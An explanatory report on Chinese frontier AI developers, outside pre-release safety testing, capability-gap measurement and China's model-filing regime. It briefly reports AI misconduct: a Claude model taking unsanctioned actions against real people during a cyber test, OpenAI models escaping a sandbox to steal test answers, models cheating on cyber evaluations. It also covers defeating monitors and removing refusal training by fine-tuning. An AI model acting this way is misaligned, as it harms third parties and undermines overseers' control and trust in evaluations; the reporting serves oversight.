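# Chinese Frontier AI Developers and International Safety Testing Before Release

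## The Chinese developers and what testing before release involves

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Most of the strongest come from American companies, but a handful of Chinese companies follow within months, and most of them publish models for anyone to download. The skills that make such models useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Since about the start of 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have therefore tested some Western models before release. Chinese developers mostly do not take part in this testing. Their models are tested instead by Chinese regulators and institutes, by the companies' own staff, and, after release, by foreign institutes.

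### Nine companies

The nine companies usually listed as China's leading AI developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), MiniMax and StepFun. The research firm SemiAnalysis used this list when it reviewed Chinese safety disclosures in 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

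Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies for which AI is one business among several. The other five are startups. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, is the best known abroad, because its R1 model set off a fall in the chip maker Nvidia's shares in January 2025 that was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company in US stock market history. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese open models, found that a company's size affects what it releases. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a family of models in different sizes.

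The count of nine developers is a convention. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) listed a model from the phone maker Xiaomi among the leaders that Moonshot had just overtaken.

| Developer | Newest flagship, early December 2026 | Launch | Weights public? |
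|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | No |
| ByteDance | Doubao 2.1 Pro | 23 June 2026 | No |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 4 November 2026 | Yes, since 20 November |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | Yes, since 24 November |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (latest confirmed) | By April 2026 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Yes, since early November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (latest confirmed) | 14 August 2026 | Yes, since late August |
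| MiniMax | Not confirmed | | |
| StepFun | Not confirmed | | |

The rows for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Baidu are less certain than the others. DeepSeek and Z.ai release models often, so either may have a newer flagship than the one shown. A smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash-1017, was already in circulation by October. Baidu's entry is its newest ERNIE model, but it is a preview, and a stronger version of ERNIE 5.5 may follow.

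ByteDance's entry, Doubao 2.1 Pro, is old because its successor is late. The company released it through its cloud API and its own apps, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Lucia (2026) reports in *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* that Doubao 2.2 was due in August and had not appeared by 7 December. The model is closed but widely used, and Lucia cites an estimate of 419 million monthly users for Doubao in September.

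Companies also change their policies on openness. Baidu's chief executive was one of the most vocal Chinese advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released ERNIE 4.5 openly. Alibaba published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships but kept those of Qwen4-Max closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It is therefore safer to describe individual models as open or closed than to apply either label to a company.

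### Why publishing the weights is a second release

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Qwen4-Max has about 2.4 trillion of them and Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 trillion. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

A developer can offer a model without releasing its weights. Users then send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software use the model, and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through these servers, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them, fix flaws quickly, or withdraw the model entirely.

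A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, because the filters and monitoring stay on its server. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, is retained in the weights, but anyone who has them can remove much of it with further training, known as fine-tuning. DeepSeek acknowledged this difference between hosted and open-weight models in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. The company assesses its hosted service and its weights separately, and its policy requires tests of every model it plans to open-source without the server-side protections, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

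The developer also cannot take the weights back. It can delete its own download page, but the copies remain, and no one has a list of who holds them. Meinhardt and colleagues, writing about how to measure adoption, note that people run open models on whatever machines they have, so no central source can show how far a model has spread. The licences often give holders a legal right to keep using the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, for example, came with standard open-source licences that permit broad use, modification and redistribution. Other people also build new models from the copies. In September 2025, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

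For an open-weight model, then, "before release" can refer to either of two dates. In the autumn of 2026 they usually fell about two weeks apart:

- Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November and promised the weights, along with system cards (documents that describe a model and its testing), "in the coming days". The weights followed on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).
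- Baidu opened its API on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It released the weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).
- Moonshot put K3.1 Pro into its apps and API on 23 October and promised on its Kimi site to publish the weights by 4 November. It had done so by the 5th, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

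Those two weeks are useful for testing because outsiders can already probe the model through the API and the developer can still withhold the weights. A serious finding in that period could stop the release of the weights, whereas one made a month later would not affect the copies already in circulation. However, ordinary API customers test the model together with any filters the host has added, and the downloadable version will not include those filters.

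Developers have to build a safeguard into a model during training if they want it to remain after people download the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Alibaba did something similar for Qwen4-Max, although nobody outside the company can download that model. The company kept data on finding and fixing software flaws, removed data meant to strengthen attack skills, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is uncertain how long such measures last. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, a much narrower kind of system, was effective and selective but would not necessarily hold up against fine-tuning.

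### How a cooperative test runs

Pre-release testing is any safety testing before a developer offers a model to the public, including tests by the developer's own staff. In cooperative testing, the developer gives an outside evaluator access or information that the public lacks. The two government bodies that matter most here are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By late 2026 NIST had begun to call it CAISSI, though most of its work on Chinese models appeared under the name CAISI.

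The process starts with an agreement. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Each institute also needs a voluntary agreement with the developer. NIST announced its first two such agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covering access to major new models before and after release.

The developer then gives the evaluators an early version of the model. This may be a snapshot, saved before the model is finished, in which case the public later gets a slightly different version from the one tested. In November 2025, UK AISI published tests of whether several of Anthropic's Claude models behave as their developer and users intend. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

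Sometimes the developer also switches off safeguards, because an evaluator learns little about whether a model can write attack code if the model refuses to try. The evaluator first measures the model's ability without safeguards, then separately tests how hard they are to get past once they are back on. This kind of access can be dangerous. During a cyber evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. UK AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and says that more work remains.

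The tests cover a fairly stable set of dangers. In May 2024 UK AISI listed cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the ability to act as an agent (to carry out a long task with little supervision), and the strength of safeguards. The quickest method is to ask the model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. To test cyber capabilities, evaluators set "capture the flag" puzzles, where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. They also run simulations of a whole attack with many steps. To test safeguards, staff look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse.

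Scores from such tests are easy to misread. UK AISI has shown that an agent's measured capability rises when evaluators let it use more computing power, so a low score may reflect a limit on computing power. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff therefore analyse transcripts of what the model did as well as counting successes. This analysis takes time, which early access provides.

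Finally, the testers report to the developer. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer then decides whether to fix a problem, delay the launch or go ahead anyway.

Two joint tests from late 2024 are the standard early examples. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, and jailbreaks that were already public got past them in most cases. Both companies received the findings before launch. UK AISI published its account of the Sonnet test on 19 November 2024 and of the o1 test on 18 December, some weeks after each model had come out. Outside readers could learn what the institutes had measured, but they had no good way to tell whether either company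 had changed anything as a result.

### What Western developers have agreed to since

UK AISI says it has "priority access to top models". In September 2025 it described ongoing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, which covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. In July 2026 one of its teams also reported on attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies run internally. None of the company partnerships announced on its blog is with a Chinese developer.

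The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to collaborate with leading American developers. In 2026 the United States also introduced a review window, a period before launch in which the government can examine a new model. These "approval windows" for new models "remain voluntary", according to *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, a comment published in July 2026 by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute.

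The comment also raises a problem of timing, because a review tied to the launch date cannot prevent harm that a model does while it is still inside the laboratory. During an internal evaluation that month, OpenAI models reportedly found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they took the answers to the test they were being given. This happened before any window for outside review opened. Reviews of a Chinese developer's models under such a scheme would have the same limit.

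### Four degrees of participation

The claim that a Chinese company "takes part" in safety testing can mean at least four things, and outsiders learn quite different things from each.

1. *The company signs a promise.* It commits itself in public to test its models or to share what it finds. Outsiders learn what the company intends, and can hold it to that only if the promise is specific enough to check.

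2. *The company publishes its own test results.* Outsiders now have findings about a particular model, though the company chose the tests and decided what to print. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and for only nine were the results available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. With so many releases most cannot have been flagships, so the share among major models could be higher than the overall 3.6%.

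3. *Outsiders test the model after release.* With open weights they need no permission, and the developer may play no part at all. CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release in June, and it assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with UK AISI that summer. Tests like these can say a great deal about a model. They say nothing about its developer's willingness to cooperate, unless the developer helped.

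4. *The company gives outsiders access before release.* Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2024. For an open-weight model the access could come before the API opens, or in the weeks between the API launch and the publication of the weights. In the second case it would have to include something ordinary customers lack, such as the weights themselves or a version without the server's filters.

A company can reach the third degree without reaching the first or second. CAISI tested V4 Pro, for example, without needing DeepSeek to sign anything. Only at the fourth degree could an outside evaluator find a problem while the developer can still withhold the model from the public, and only the fourth requires the company to give an outsider access.

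China's filing rules require testing before a service opens to the public, but that is a separate matter because it is mandatory and foreign evaluators have no role in it.

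## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and how the gap is measured

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models from under two months to about eight months behind the best American ones. Analysts used different tests and different methods of converting scores into months. CAISI, the American government's testing body, documented its tests most fully, and its estimate of the gap is one of the longest.

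### CAISI's scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually marked by computer, and its result is usually a percentage. Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to combine, since 90% on an easy test may show less ability than 40% on a hard one. School examiners have the same problem when students take different exams. They use item response theory, which uses students' right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI used this method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

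It used the simplest version of the theory, which has one parameter per task, the task's difficulty. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities, so one number per model is enough. Describing each model with one number is a strong assumption, because it implies that a better model's odds exceed a weaker one's by the same factor on chemistry questions, Python bugs and abstract puzzles.

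CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, looking for the abilities and difficulties that best matched the successes and failures. It gave five subject domains equal weight, and within each domain it gave the benchmarks equal weight. It then reported ability on a stretched scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. (CAISI describes 200 points as three times the odds, which is the same scale with the square root of ten rounded down.)

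On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 solves 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, a difference too small to notice.

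### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the public weights on cloud GPUs, with the settings DeepSeek recommends and the model's maximum reasoning effort. It used nine benchmarks:

- The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles that CAISI selected from a platform at Arizona State University.
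- Two benchmarks cover software engineering. SWE-Bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source projects. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, asks it to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.
- FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond test expert-level science.
- ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a version whose tasks are not public.
- Three sets of competition problems test mathematics.

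PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are the two held-out benchmarks, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on the questions.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
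| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **Overall** | **Points, with 95% interval** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

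V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries' best public models also showed a gap of roughly eight months.

Few of the percentages in the table look like a fourteenfold difference in odds, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If a benchmark had only two tasks, and V4 solved the first 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time, V4 would average 50%. A model 460 points stronger would average about 56%, because it could barely improve on the first task and would still usually fail the second. The fitted scale corrects for this, provided the formula describes the models well.

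V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in mathematics and science, but finished 199 points below it overall. It won those four by one to five percentage points and lost the cyber benchmark and the two held-out ones by 14 to 17 percentage points.

### Why DeepSeek's own figures give two months

DeepSeek's technical report showed V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. Much of the difference from CAISI's figure comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks based on results. V4 did worst on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out. The science and mathematics rows above, taken alone, would support DeepSeek's reading quite well.

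Held-out tasks matter because public benchmark questions and answers spread across the internet and can end up in training data. Developers can also tune a model towards a well-known test without copying any answers. In software engineering tests, V4 was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 points behind on the private PortBench.

The scores in the table are not enough to conclude that V4 had learned the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pair of scores (73% and 41%, against V4's 74% and 44%). PortBench may just be harder, so that weaker models from any country fall further behind on it.

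The agent set-up can also affect scores. In agent tests, a model works through software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again, and a developer may have tuned that software to its own model. CAISI used the same standard agent for every model. It also capped the weighted count of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) at 500,000 per task on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench and the cyber puzzles. These caps disadvantage models that need more tokens to reach an answer. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budgets. This affects all the models, though not necessarily equally.

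### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI works closely with American developers, which could bias its choice of tests in their favor. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop one after seeing V4 do well on it, but the set could still have favored American models from the start. To check that it had run V4 properly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a gross configuration error unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, and V4 trailed American models by more on the agent tests.

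The weighting is harder to defend as more than a convention. Cyber and abstract reasoning are each measured by only one of the nine benchmarks, so those two benchmarks carry two fifths of the weight, and V4 did badly on both. The three mathematics benchmarks share one fifth, and they barely separate the models because every model in the table scored at least 90% on all of them. V4's cyber score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on a subset of the puzzles and used the fitted model to fill in the rest.

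*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the data normally used with item response theory, the statistical model behind CAISI's analysis. A school exam may have thousands of students, whereas CAISI had 35 models, some of them closely related. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicted results well, but this version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI did not explain in May how it fitted PortBench, which gives partial marks, into a formula for right and wrong answers, though it promised a longer account of the method.

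These objections make "eight months" less precise than it sounds. The intervals in the table reflect only uncertainty within the chosen model and suite, so they don't cover these objections. I don't expect the objections to shrink the gap to two months, because V4 was also well behind in UK AISI's cyber tests, described below.

CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded models that were significantly weaker than V4 on public benchmarks or significantly more expensive per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Those figures cover only tasks that both models solved. They also leave out both held-out benchmarks, PortBench because it gives partial marks and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. With expensive American models excluded, the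 comparison can't show what a buyer would save by switching from one. UK AISI did compare V4 with an expensive model, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. It found an average cost of $0.28 for V4 and $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

### Percentage gaps on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards, by contrast, suggest that the gap is small. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

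A percentage gap is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. On an Elo-type scale, the zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. V4's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but if CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, the gap would be 4% without any change in the models. So a 2.7% gap on a leaderboard does not necessarily contradict an eight-month lag.

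The measured gap also depends on how difficult the tests are. At the end of April, *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), a post by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. By mid-June the firm had revised the index, which lowered the scores to 44 and 55 and widened the gap from 8 points to 11 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

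### Turning scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag in the usual way, as the time between its release and the first date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so exact matches are rare. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months before K2.6's release, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 more than eight months before it. K2.6 therefore has a lag of five months under this definition, even though it scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

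This helps explain why Epoch AI's estimates of the gap in months and in points seem inconsistent. Epoch found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points. But in a separate analysis, it found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024, and at that pace 8 points take almost seven months. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models, whether open or closed, have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

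The choice of index can matter more than the definition. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied one method to two indexes. K3 trailed the US frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score.

Like CAISI, Epoch uses item response theory, but it applies the method to whole benchmarks and estimates how sharply each one separates models, as well as how hard it is. The Artificial Analysis index at the time gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. Neither index can replace direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

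### The lag in cyber skills

UK AISI has tested Chinese models directly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The comparison is between open and closed models, but V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the two open models AISI tested in 2026, are both Chinese.

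The shorter end of the range comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They range from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. This partly addresses the concern that a low token limit creates the gap.

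The longer end of the range comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier. V4 therefore trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this test, close to CAISI's overall figure.

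AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't always tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

### Standings in late 2026

Chinese developers have released stronger models since these tests. The table uses scores from the Artificial Analysis index, which are not comparable across versions. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 46 on version 5.0.1 (Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models). Each score therefore needs to be compared with the best closed model's score on the same version.

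| Model | Developer | Index version | Score | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 5.0.1, November | 46 | About 57–58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 5.0.1, November | 33 | About 57–58 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 5.0.1, November | 32 | About 57–58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | 4.3, September | 36 | 53 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 4.1, June | 44 | 60 |

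The figure of 57–58 follows from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points below the top closed models in early December. The September scores come from Artificial Analysis, which listed an August update of V4 Pro. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported on 8 December that MiniMax had announced a new flagship, M4, with 2.7 trillion parameters. The November ranking predates M4, and the claim that M4 is strong among open-weight models comes from MiniMax itself.

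Moonshot is well ahead of the other Chinese developers in the November ranking. DeepSeek and Z.ai are 13 and 14 points behind it, about level with Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31 and is an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines. A single figure for the Chinese lag therefore mostly describes Moonshot's best model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a 93-day lag behind the proprietary frontier for that model on 3 December.

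### How much time the lag gives governments

When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, governments want to know how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the same skill. UK AISI calls this interval preparation time, because network defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open equivalent. Nobody can measure the interval until the open model is released.

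In one recent case, the gap was about five months. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it scored 50 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a minor revision of that version in October, and its weights were public by 5 November. The gap was longer in forecasts based on ECI. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement on 7 April, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes that past trends continue and uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

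General ability is an imperfect guide to how soon dangerous skills will spread. Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier on general leaderboards but far behind it on offensive cyber tasks in the joint British and American test, The Decoder reported. Moonshot also removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, so the model's cyber score may not match its high overall score. AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

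All the lags above are measured from release dates, so they leave out anything American companies have built but not released. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A government that tests a model while it is still internal gains that time over one that waits for the public launch.

For planning, a lag of four or five months is a safer assumption than eight. Eight months is close to an average, and an unusually fast developer is the one most likely to cause trouble. Evaluators can use those months to test closed models and learn which skills are coming, but these tests cannot show how an open model will behave or how easily someone can strip its safeguards. Jack Clark notes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to powerful models and that governments can intervene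 through them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his point holds for open weights from any country. Evaluators therefore still have to test each open model, ideally before its weights are released.

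## Testing inside China: legal filing, state benchmarks and research institutes

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it, send the results to the government and let officials try it. Britain and the United States don't require this, and their institutes rely on voluntary agreements. But the Chinese tests mostly check whether a model's answers break rules on politics, discrimination, pornography and other people's rights. Chinese research institutes have begun to test for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, though no Chinese rule yet makes a launch depend on those results.

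### From self-assessment to launch

Seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, that phrase covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

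The law gives few details of the procedure. The fullest public account comes from a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company typically goes through these steps:

1. It registers its algorithm. This procedure dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality.
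2. It tests its training data and its model, and writes a self-assessment report.
3. It makes a second, much more demanding filing for generative models. The company attaches the report, its user agreement, its instructions to the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials, or possibly contractors, then try out the model before launch.
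5. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.

The lawyers disagreed on some points, including whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward documents to Beijing. Scholars have disagreed about whether the system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who said that many firms only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The evidence about the test accounts supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. It is hard to tell how strict the officials are, because they publish only successful filings and a company that falls short can try again.

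By August 2024, 190 models had completed filing. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, including 133 added in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter local registration, which is available to products that call an already filed model through its API. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, filing costs tens of thousands of yuan and takes months of review, which is a burden mainly for small startups.

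Before a service launches, Chinese officials get a test account that lets them talk to the model much as a customer would. UK AISI and CAISI have sometimes had greater access, receiving versions without safeguards.

### The 31 risks and the pass rates

The self-assessment follows a technical standard. The first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. This version required the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part to sign an in-house report. The same person could sign in two of these roles.

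A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). Some of the companies it applies to helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The standard lists 31 risks in five categories.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
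|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
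| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

The developer writes its own test questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000, and the minimums in the table account for 1,130, so the developer can distribute the other 870 as it chooses. The developer should update the bank at least once a month.

Two more question banks, with at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two categories. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. Without this second bank, a developer could pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

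The company then draws random samples from its data and its question banks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
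| Answers to the main bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

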